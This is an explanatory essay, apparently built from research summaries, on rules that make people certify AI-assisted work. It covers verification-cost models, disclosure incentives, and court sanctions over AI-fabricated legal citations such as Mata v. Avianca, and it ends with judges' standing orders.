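# Rules that make submitters certify AI-assisted work

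## Why readers ask producers to certify AI-assisted work

Courts, scientific journals, online platforms, professional bodies and software projects now often ask people who submit work made with artificial intelligence (AI) to sign a statement about it. A lawyer may have to certify that every case cited in a brief exists. A researcher may have to list the tasks in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, helped with a paper. Someone who uploads a realistic synthetic video may have to tick a box. In these statements, called attestations, submitters say how they made or checked their work, and they can be penalized over what they say. The person who makes an attestation and is responsible for it is the signer.

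Most of these rules are meant to shift the job of checking whether work is sound from readers to producers. The readers who used to do it (judges, referees, the maintainers of a software project) are running out of time. An attestation rule works if faulty work stays out or is marked so that readers can tell it from sound work.

### Cheap production, costly checking

The effort of writing used to filter out some submissions, though nobody had planned it that way. A long brief or a carefully tailored job application took hours, so nobody could send out hundreds, and people with little to offer had less reason to write one. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small programming jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation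 better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting completion. The paper also simulated a market without this signal, in which employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation uses data from before language models spread, so it estimates what the signal had been worth rather than measuring what has happened since.

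*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models the same mechanism mathematically in peer review, where journals have independent experts assess papers before publication. Research of ambitious scope is hard to imitate, so an editor can use scope to guess which papers come from strong researchers. When research becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate that scope too. Past a certain point, making research easier to produce stops increasing the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor allocates reviewers' time as well as possible. This happens because the editor can't see quality directly. In a version of the model where quality is visible, easier production does no harm.

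Journal submissions have jumped. According to company figures that Achim collects, Elsevier received about 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, and submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025. By comparison, the volume of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. In one large submission system, the share of review invitations that experts accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same years, so the number accepted probably stayed about the same. AI did not start this decline, since at six journals in ecology and evolution the share of invitations that led to a finished review had already dropped from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

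Reviewers outside science are under pressure too. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Naito argues that real review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose 1,000 papers at three hours each exactly fill 3,000 available hours. If submissions rise by 30% and the hours do not, each paper gets about two hours and twenty minutes, or some papers get none. Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if growth continues, since submissions growing 30% a year would fill a doubled capacity in 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. It covers only work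 that no mechanical check can show to be correct, which includes legal argument and most of science but not mathematical proofs that a computer can verify line by line.

Checking has not become easier along with writing, partly because it requires understanding, which writers used to gain as they wrote. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which uses "vibe researching" to mean leaving most of a research project to an AI agent, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. This claim is based on experience rather than measurement, though most programmers would recognise it. Readers also can't judge from a text's length how long it will take to check, since a short answer from a language model can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

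In *Managing Verification Debt*, the engineers Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) define verification debt as the checking that remains before anyone can rely on a claim. The debt begins when someone uses an unexamined AI contribution in a later claim or decision, even if the claim is true. An idea that a researcher openly treats as a guess creates no debt until it becomes the premise of an experiment. Reviewers inherit any checking that submitters leave undone, and by then the sources and early assumptions are harder to reconstruct. Celik and Al-Hashimi point to OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once. The results were at different stages of verification, and the company later revised or withdrew some of them.

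Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argued that efficiency favours laws that put the cost of accidents or pollution on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Where it is unclear whether an activity is worth its costs, they argued for putting those costs on whoever is best placed to judge. A producer looks like that party. As *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes, an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. The producer also decides how much to submit, which no reader can do.

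AI weakens one part of this argument, however. Traditional authors could check their work more easily than anyone else because they had done it and knew where it was shaky. Someone who submits a language model's output may know little more about it than the reader does, and sometimes less. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a novice may need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes. If a beginner sends AI-written code to an expert maintainer, the maintainer may well be able to check any single item with less effort. The case for placing the burden on the beginner then rests on volume, because one expert cannot check everyone's submissions.

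### Three kinds of attestation

Rules that look alike require different statements. A *disclosure of AI use* states whether, and sometimes how, the submitter used AI, for example "solely for grammar checking and polishing the writing". A *verification certificate* states that the submitter has checked the work, for example "The authors reviewed and verified all AI-assisted work." *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) adapted both wordings from real statements in papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A *provenance label* is a mark, visible to viewers or hidden in a file, indicating that AI made or altered the content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites the words "Imagined with AI" on Facebook and Instagram.

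For a reader who wants to know whether a text is accurate, only the verification certificate helps. An author can honestly disclose AI use and still submit a paper full of mistakes. A lawyer who has never used a chatbot can miscite a case from memory, an error that a disclosure rule would not cover but a certificate that every citation exists would. Provenance labels, which serve an audience that never meets the submitter, don't establish accuracy either, since an AI-made diagram may be correct and an unretouched photograph with a false caption may mislead.

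In practice, people mix statements about use, checking and responsibility. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 ICLR papers. Most named the uses of AI and added that the authors had reviewed or verified its work. Most also said that the authors take responsibility for the content, which identifies the signer but doesn't report how AI was used or whether anyone checked its work. Some disclosures were so vague that they would be hard to prove false, which leaves little basis for a penalty. For example, "assist with writing this paper" can mean that a model fixed the commas or that it drafted the results.

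### When a submitter checks

Whether a verification certificate leads to any verification depends on what the signer stands to gain or lose. A simple model of this builds on *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. In this account, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere.

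Four quantities matter. Let c be the cost of checking the work and q the chance that unchecked work contains a serious error. Let d be the detection probability, here the chance that someone notices such an error and traces it to the signer, and S the penalty that follows. A submitter who checks pays c for certain. One who skips the check pays nothing most of the time, but with probability q × d faces the penalty. On average, skipping costs q × d × S. A submitter who cares only about his or her own costs therefore checks only if

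q × d × S > c.

Suppose a check costs $300, the work is seriously wrong one time in ten, and errors are discovered half the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real court or journal.

| Penalty (S) | Chance of a serious error (q) | Expected penalty for skipping (q × d × S, with d = 50%) | Cost of checking (c) | What the submitter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
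| $3,000 | 10% | $150 | $300 | Skips the check |
| $10,000 | 10% | $500 | $300 | Checks |
| $10,000 | 2% | $100 | $300 | Skips the check |

The bottom row shows what happens when the AI improves and the rule stays the same. For checking to pay, the penalty has to exceed $6,000 at an error rate of 10% and $30,000 at 2%. A $10,000 penalty is too small at the 2% rate even if detection is certain, because the expected penalty for not checking is only $200, less than the cost of checking. If 1,000 people submit work under that penalty and a check catches every error, the reader receives no faulty items with the weaker AI, because everyone checks, and 20 with the better AI, because nobody does.

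Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable. If an uncaught error does harm H to other people, checking is worthwhile for everyone as a group when q × H exceeds c, which at q = 2% means harm above $15,000. An error in a court filing that can lose a client's case probably does that much harm, but one in a club newsletter does not. But the submitter weighs d × S, while everyone else would weigh H. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives the same conflict for employees, who can benefit from handing a task to AI and checking it lightly even when this leaves the employer worse off than with no AI at all.

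That paper also includes the cost of redoing the task when a worker finds an error, which the four-letter model leaves out. If r is the cost of the repair, the condition becomes q × (d × S − r) > c, and in the middle row of the table a submitter goes back to skipping the check if repairs would cost more than $2,000. People who suspect that a check would find an expensive error therefore have the least reason to do one.

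*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case with real documents, in which an AI reviewer checks short AI-drafted financial briefs against the companies' quarterly reports. The instructions count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Nine lookups cover every line of a brief, so a full check takes 27 minutes and could prevent a loss of 600. It is therefore worth doing exactly when the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer could also check only part of a brief, and it did this less than it should have, though the mistake did little harm in this task. The experiment tested one model and no people.

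Human submitters are less calculating than the formula implies, and many check their work because they take professional pride in it or need the result to be right. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of scientists who say AI saves them time spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The formula describes submitters without these motives, who are the people a rule has to reach.

For them, a rule changes behaviour only if it raises d or S, lowers c, or corrects a mistaken belief about q. A new form to sign may do one of these things, or none. If a court could already fine the lawyer the same amount for the same error, and was just as likely to notice it, the signature doesn't change any term in the inequality.

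Doubling d has the same effect in the formula as doubling S. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, and adds that none of the prominent theories explain why. The two also differ for an overloaded reader, because raising d usually means that someone on the reader's side must check more work, and the rule was introduced because checking time was short. Raising S takes little extra effort in theory. A reader could inspect one submission in twenty and punish severely, as long as submitters can pay the penalty and institutions are willing to impose it for what may have been carelessness.

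Lowering c avoids both problems. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, points out that testing whether cited passages exist costs almost nothing. If a tool cut the price of a check from $300 to $50, the submitter in the bottom row of the table would start checking again, even with the same penalty. The saving applies only to what the tool tests, so a lawyer would still have to determine whether a real case supports the argument.

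The belief about q may be the easiest to change. A lawyer who assumes that a chatbot looks up its cases in a database will think the risk of a fabricated citation (a reference to a case that does not exist) is near zero. Someone who believes q is 1% when it is really 10% sees an expected penalty of $50 in the middle row and skips the check. If told the true figure, the same person sees an expected penalty of $500 and checks. A certificate that names the danger can therefore work as a warning even if nobody enforces it, but only for signers who did not already know about the danger.

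### The separate decision to disclose

Let g be the chance that someone discovers hidden AI use, F the penalty for hiding it, and R the damage to the submitter's reputation from admitting it. A self-interested submitter discloses only if g × F exceeds R. This condition does not depend on the quality of the work or the effort of checking it. A submitter may therefore find it worthwhile to disclose AI use but not to check the work, and the reader then receives an honest disclosure about work the submitter has not checked.

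The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, in which more than 5,000 participants consistently placed less trust in people who said they had used AI. Hiding AI use is also risky. In another University of Arizona account, the researchers say that being found out later seems to erode trust even more. But a submitter who is confident of never being found out is still better off keeping quiet, as some scientific authors evidently do.

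The size of R depends on what AI use the person admits to. In the research that Leysen and colleagues review, readers discount AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, though one study of machine-learning experts found no penalty for either in paper abstracts. Their own experiment changed only the AI-use statement in 150 real ICLR submissions and had six AI systems review them. Across 23,652 reviews, admitting to AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done all the work, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments with the authors reviewing each step. If human referees react the same way, which nobody has yet tested with such statements, authors have little reason to hide light use and some reason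 to describe heavy use as light. They could do so without lying outright because, as Leysen and colleagues remark of real statements, the word "assisted" fits any share of the work.

Wu and colleagues model how creators on an online platform choose between disclosing and hiding AI use. Viewers value content less when it is labelled as AI-made, and the platform's detector is sometimes wrong. Creators caught hiding AI use lose more of their viewers' esteem, and the platform can add a penalty. Suppose AI content is as good as human content, the detector is right 60% of the time, and exposure lowers the content's value to viewers by another 20%. With no penalty, disclosing is better than hiding only for creators whose audiences value labelled content at 77% or more of the value of unlabelled content. A penalty worth 30% of the content's value lowers that threshold to 42%. As enforcement tightens,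 creators with the most tolerant audiences therefore start disclosing first, and those with the most suspicious audiences start last. In the model, a disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit, and once AI content is valuable enough, the platform does best to set no penalty.

A reputational model can also fail to predict who discloses AI use. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) reports that, in the raw data, papers with a single author disclosed more often than papers from teams of any larger size. If all authors felt alike about disclosure, the model would predict the opposite. The paper reasons that an economist who writes alone has the most to lose from an admission, because it identifies the one person who could have used the tool, while a team can leave open who did. Habit, or a solo author's freedom to decide without consulting anyone, may matter more than the fear of blame.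 The study also cautions that authors who make no statement may still have used AI.

Naito argues that when nobody can verify disclosures at scale, readers still have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated, so a disclosure rule doesn't reduce the amount of reviewing.

### What the reader learns from a signature

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are faulty, and begins to require a verification certificate. If all 1,000 submitters sign, the faulty share among signed papers is still 10%, and the editor has learned nothing from the signatures. Now suppose the requirement leads submitters to withdraw half the faulty papers. The faulty share falls to about 5.3% (50 of 950), but the editor still has 950 papers to read and doesn't know which 50 are faulty. To bring the share down to 1%, submitters would have to withdraw about 91 of the 100 faulty papers.

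A certificate lowers the share of faulty papers only to the extent that it discourages faulty work more than sound work. If the form is so burdensome that half the sound papers are also withheld, 50 faulty papers remain among 500, and the share is back at 10%.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, stated that a signal distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more; otherwise everyone invests in it alike. In his example, able workers can get an education at half the cost to others, so an employer can require a level that only the able find worth reaching. Signing a certificate takes the same second whether or not the signer has checked the work, so any difference in cost has to come from the penalty for a false one. With a $10,000 penalty and the 10% error rate and 50% detection rate used above, a false certificate carries an expected cost of $500, while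 an honest one, after a thorough check, carries none. If either the penalty S or the detection rate d is zero, the expected cost is the same for both.

Spence also distinguished people who appear in a market often enough to build a reputation for accurate reports from people who appear too rarely to bother. A lawyer who practises before the same few judges has a reason to sign truthfully beyond any fine, while someone who submits one patch to a software project from an anonymous account has little such reason.

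Even a certificate that filters out faulty papers can be overwhelmed. If easier production raises the number of faulty papers from 100 to 500 while the number of sound ones stays at 900, and the certificate still turns away half of the faulty ones, 250 remain among 1,150, or about 22%. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model what may follow when the certificate is a journal's own endorsement. They define its credibility as the share of endorsed work that is genuine. As that share falls, the endorsement is worth less to authors of genuine work, some of them stop submitting, and the share falls further. The decline can be sudden in the model, because the state in which good authors still take part disappears at once when the amount of endorsed junk passes a certain level.

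## The lawyer's signature and the penalties behind it

American lawyers had to certify their work long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts, anyone who signs a paper, files it or later argues for it certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

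Rule 11 does not mention AI, but an invented case is not existing law, and a signer who looked it up would find that out. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), guidance from the chambers of Oklahoma federal magistrate judge Jason A. Robertson, treats the signature as certifying that the cited authorities exist and that the filing represents them accurately. It also requires a human to verify them. Still, Rule 11 requires an inquiry rather than a correct answer, so a lawyer who researches a point properly but gets the law wrong has not broken it.

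Rule 11 sanctions can begin with an opponent's request or with the judge. An opponent must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. If the signer does neither, the court decides whether the conduct was objectively unreasonable. A judge who acts without a request need not offer this grace period, but the federal appeals court that covers New York requires the judge to find bad faith, which includes strongly suspecting that something is false and choosing not to check. A careless lawyer can therefore often avoid sanctions under the rule by withdrawing the paper in time after an opponent spots a fake case.

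### Competence, candour and supervision

Lawyers must also follow their state's conduct rules, and can lose their licence for breaking them. The duty of competence includes understanding the benefits and risks of the technology they use. The duty of candour forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, and requires them to correct any they have made. The duty of supervision makes senior lawyers responsible for seeing that juniors and assistants follow the same rules.

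According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), a lawyer who unknowingly files a fabricated citation has failed in competence and diligence. The lawyer also breaches the duty of candour by continuing to rely on the case after learning that it is false or receiving a strong warning.

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory and creates no new duty. Lawyers don't need to become experts in AI, but they must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do. Before filing anything in court, they must review the tool's output, including its citations, and correct any errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI use and make sure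 staff are trained.

The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge the client for time spent checking an AI draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. In the model from the previous section, this shifts much of the checking cost c to the client. A lawyer working for a fixed fee, or for a share of the winnings, still bears all of it and has more reason to skip the check.

Some states have begun to write the duty to check into their own rules. The State Bar of California has proposed changing its candour rule to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings (the points of law a court decided) are not fabricated. The Colorado Supreme Court has already amended its conduct rules to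 warn lawyers that careless AI use can lead to violations, according to the Denver Gazette's *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026).

The usual candour rule bans only knowingly false statements, so a lawyer who never checked can plead ignorance. California's draft would close this gap by making the failure to check a breach of candour. The Texas proposal adds less for lawyers who already have to make a reasonable inquiry, although it does state plainly what signers are vouching for.

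### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first prominent case of AI-fabricated citations in the federal courts was Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the treaty that governs international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote the response using ChatGPT for nearly all of his research, and ChatGPT invented several of the decisions he cited. Schwartz was not entitled to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

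Two weeks later, in March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases cited in the filing. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz then prepared an affidavit with excerpts of the fake decisions attached, and LoDuca signed that too. In one excerpt, supposedly from a federal appeals court, the plaintiff changed partway through from a dead man's family to a passenger bumped from a flight. Schwartz did not admit that ChatGPT had supplied the cases until ten weeks after Avianca's warning.

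Schwartz testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." But he had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and said nothing, which counted heavily against him. Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca*, found that both Schwartz and LoDuca had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed the first document without any inquiry and had sworn to the affidavit without any basis. To win more time, he had also told the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away.

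Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm together. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every real judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He set the sum at what he thought would deter a repetition, given the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the bad publicity they had already suffered. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April, which means that much of the punishment was for what they did after the error came to light. Avianca did not ask for its legal fees and received nothing for exposing the fakes.

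### Penalties since *Mata*

By 2026, lawyers could no longer expect courts to accept Schwartz's explanation. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that ignorance of the risk was certainly no longer an excuse, if it had ever been one. The court ordered a lawyer, Heather Hersh, to pay $2,500 over a reply brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She had filed it in an appeal about sanctions against another lawyer at her firm.

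Checking that the cited cases exist would not have caught many of Hersh's errors. She cited one real decision as reversing a sanctions award that it had affirmed. When the court asked for an explanation, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges checked the summaries on the free databases she named and found none of her quotations. They concluded that she had used AI to draft most or all of the brief and had checked nothing, and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. A magistrate judge had already found her reckless in a different case in June 2025. He did not fine her but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine.

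Nine days before that decision, the Tenth Circuit ordered Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer licensed in Maryland, to pay Frontier Airlines $1,000 towards the cost of dealing with errors in her brief (*Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, 2026). She was suing the airline on her own behalf, and the brief cited seven cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court told her to produce them, she admitted using the chatbot and not verifying its output. The judges also sent their decision to Maryland's disciplinary authority. They counted in her favour her honesty and remorse, and how new lawyers' use of AI was when she filed in January 2025. They did not need to find bad faith, because the rule on frivolous appeals requires only reckless disregard of a lawyer's duties. Justice Gorsuch denied her application for a stay in May 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*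 (2026).

English courts have ordered lawyers to pay modest sums while threatening much heavier penalties. In *Ayinde*, decided in 2025, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against the London borough of Haringey. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The High Court then considered whether to bring proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. It held that her conduct met the threshold but decided against proceedings, partly because she was so junior and questions remained about her supervision. It referred her to her regulator and warned the profession's leaders that guidance alone was not enough.

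Fines in these American cases have not risen since *Mata*, and on their own they are too small to make a purely self-interested lawyer check the work. In the first set of illustrative figures earlier, checking costs $300, while the expected cost of skipping it is $125 when the fine is $2,500. Some lawyers pay nothing. Restrepo and colleagues point to *United States v. Cohen*, where the court did not find bad faith and imposed no sanction.

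For most lawyers, the damage to their reputation and career probably does more harm than the fine. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes the case of Michael Morgan, of the national injury firm Morgan & Morgan. A federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned him in 2025 for allowing motions to be filed that cited eight cases invented by the firm's own AI platform. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in an unrelated case, noting that he had not shown he had learned from his mistakes. A lawyer who expects to ask many courts for permission to appear can lose far more from such refusals than from a $5,000 penalty.

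### When one lawyer drafts and another signs

Under Rule 11, the lawyer who signs a filing certifies it, but that lawyer may not know how it was drafted. This problem is common in federal litigation because many courts require lawyers from elsewhere to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted there who often files what the others have written. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a brief with AI citation errors from such a team. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found all three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The local lawyer, who was not sanctioned, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

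If he was spared because he accepted responsibility, the outcome fits *Fletcher* and *Amarsingh*, where candour also affected the sanction. If the late arrival of the draft counted in his favour, signers have a reason to prefer late drafts, because they can be blamed for less when they have less time to check. Their signatures would then represent only nominal review, which is formal approval by someone who has not examined the work. He still has the finding of a violation on his record.

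In 2023, LoDuca also signed a colleague's research and fared worse. He relied on having worked with Schwartz for 25 years, but he knew that Schwartz had no experience of federal practice and asked no questions. He then signed again after a warning, and lied about the vacation. Castel assessed each lawyer's knowledge separately, as the law requires, but made them jointly liable for the same $5,000 penalty.

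The judge in Morgan's Wyoming case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, split the penalty instead. He fined the lawyer who had drafted the motions $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. He fined Morgan and another colleague, whose signatures were on the motions though they had not read them, $1,000 each. This approach seems better because the drafter knows AI was involved and can most easily check the citations, while smaller fines still give the others a reason to ask where they came from.

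In a second English case, which the High Court decided together with *Ayinde*, a client had done his own legal research with AI, and his solicitor put it before the court unchecked. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on his client for the accuracy of legal research. It referred the solicitor to his regulator.

Rule 11 also makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. This extends responsibility to the people who decide on training and research tools. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT after his firm's subscription to a legal database proved inadequate for federal cases, and the firm bought a fuller subscription once it faced sanctions.

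### People without lawyers

Many of the known cases involve people who represent themselves. Rule 11 binds them too, since its text covers any "attorney or unrepresented party". The U.S. Supreme Court has held that the rule even binds clients who have a lawyer but sign a paper themselves. Under Robertson's guidance, people without lawyers are also expected to make a reasonable inquiry.

In practice the duty is looser for non-lawyers. An inquiry has to be reasonable "under the circumstances", and a tenant with a phone is in different circumstances from a law firm. American courts also read non-lawyers' filings generously. The Tenth Circuit refused Amarsingh that leeway because she was a lawyer. The conduct rules on competence, candour and supervision do not apply to non-lawyers. They have no licence to lose, and most do not plan to appear before the same judge again, so they have little reputation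 at stake. Spence thought that concern for reputation would keep frequent participants honest.

Checking is also harder for people who use a chatbot in place of a lawyer. They can look up whether a case exists, but many of them use a chatbot because they can't read an opinion well enough to judge whether it supports their argument.

Courts have responded unevenly. In December 2025 the Tenth Circuit dismissed a self-represented woman's appeal because her brief cited 11 fictitious cases, the Denver Gazette reported. The following March, the Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned a man about what looked like AI misuse in his reply brief and several motions. A federal court in Mississippi ordered another self-represented litigant to reimburse Amazon for the costs caused by his fabricated citations.

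Dismissal can be far harsher than the $1,000 that Amarsingh paid, because it may destroy a good claim. But it is a weaker deterrent for people with hopeless cases, who are more likely to need invented law. They lose almost nothing if their case is dismissed, while people with strong cases stand to lose a lot.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

The Fifth Circuit thinks the existing rules are sufficient. It had considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many of the judges, professors and lawyers who commented replied that signers already had to submit accurate information, and the court dropped the proposal. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that existing rules are "well equipped to handle these types of cases". Robertson takes the same view and does not ask anyone to disclose AI use. In his court,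 disclosure does not excuse an error or reduce the sanction. The existing rules also cover errors unrelated to AI, and they will not need rewriting when the tools change.

The objection is that the penalties apply only after someone else has done the signer's checking. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers did that work first, then Castel, and then the clerk of a federal appeals court in another region, who confirmed that the main fake decision was not one of its rulings. The Fifth Circuit judges compared 21 passages with their sources and then made what they called a "tremendous effort" to find the summaries that Hersh blamed. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenging a change to military health coverage found fabricated quotations in a government lawyer's brief, and the court then had to review the citations itself. If the signature is meant to spare the reader this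 work, it failed in all three cases.

The threat of punishment can lead lawyers to catch fake cases before they file, and courts never see those cases. Litigation is also better suited than journal review to catching errors, because opponents have a motive to find them that referees lack. But opponents don't always look for errors or press the ones they find. Frontier's lawyers mentioned only in passing that they could not find several of Amarsingh's cases, and an opponent without a lawyer may not look at all. Amarsingh argued that an earlier warning from Frontier would have let her correct her brief, but the Tenth Circuit rejected the excuse that others should have pointed out her errors sooner.

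Detection is also becoming harder. Elrod observed that the typical problem has moved from fake cases to real cases cited with false quotations or false statements of law. These errors pass a quick search, so someone has to read the opinion to catch them. In a public tracker that Demir cites, 933 of the 2,203 court matters involve a real authority that does not support the point it was cited for. If judges and opponents miss more of these errors, the detection probability d falls, and the same fines deter less.

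Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", despite years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. This casts doubt on the court's earlier finding that existing rules were sufficient to deter misconduct, but does not disprove it. Lawyers use AI in many more filings than they did in 2023, so the number of fabricated citations could rise even while the share of AI-assisted filings that contain one falls. The tracker also counts only the cases that someone caught.

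## Individual judges' orders on AI in the United States

Soon after *Mata*, some federal trial judges decided that filers needed a reminder of their existing duties. They wrote standing orders, which are instructions that apply to every case before one judge. A judge can issue a standing order alone, whereas a rule for a whole court needs public notice and comment.

Judge Brantley Starr in Dallas issued the first such order on May 30, 2023, three days after the *New York Times* reported on the fake cases in *Mata*. It covered generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Starr thought such programs were useful for some legal work, such as divorce forms, but not for briefs, because the programs make things up and lack a lawyer's sense of duty. Reason's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* published the text of the order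 the same day. Lawyers had to attest either that "no portion of the filing was drafted by generative artificial intelligence" or that a human had checked the AI's language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

By August, Starr had changed the certificate to the future tense. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces this version, in which lawyers and people without lawyers file one certificate when they enter a case, covering everything they will file later. The signer has not yet drafted or checked anything, so the certificate is a promise and gives Starr no information about a particular brief. It also doesn't disclose AI use, because the form on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas joins the two statements with "or" and has no box to tick. A lawyer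 who never uses a chatbot signs the same sentence as one who drafts everything with it.

Three more judges followed within ten days. Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia required filers who had used AI "in any way" to disclose it and certify that every citation was accurate. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago required filers to disclose which generative tool they had used for research or drafting, and how they had used it. Judge Stephen Vaden of the U.S. Court of International Trade was worried instead that lawyers would paste companies' confidential business information into a chatbot.

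After that burst, judges issued orders more slowly. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 orders by February 2024, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. A few judges banned AI from filings altogether. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025) found only a handful of new orders and guidelines in the first half of 2025, some of which were only reminders of Rule 11.

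Judge Nina Wang of Colorado wrote her standing order after dealing with several bad filings. In July 2025 she sanctioned two lawyers representing MyPillow head Mike Lindell. The lawyers had run a brief through AI and not checked the citations. In November she fined another lawyer and her firm $3,000, according to Ropes & Gray. Her standing order took effect seventeen days later. Judge Berger of the federal trial court in Jacksonville, Florida, issued a stricter order with much of the same language in April 2026.

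### Four wordings

The orders of Starr, Vaden, Wang and Berger look similar but require different statements in response to different events. The table uses Starr's later version. Wang's text comes from *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025), and Berger's comes from *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026).

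| Judge | What the signer attests | What triggers it | Who attests | Penalty for not complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starr (2023) | Either AI will draft nothing, or a human will check what it drafts | Entering a case | Each lawyer, or a party without one | The judge strikes the party's filings |
| Vaden (2023) | Which program drafted which passages, and that no confidential business information leaked | A submission with text drafted with the help of generative AI "on the basis of natural language prompts" | Not specified | None fixed, but after a disclosure other parties may ask for relief |
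| Wang (2025) | Use or non-use of generative AI; if it drafted anything, that a human reviewed its language and that all citations are to real authorities | Every filing | Everyone who contributed to the drafting | The judge may strike the filing, but the party may file again |
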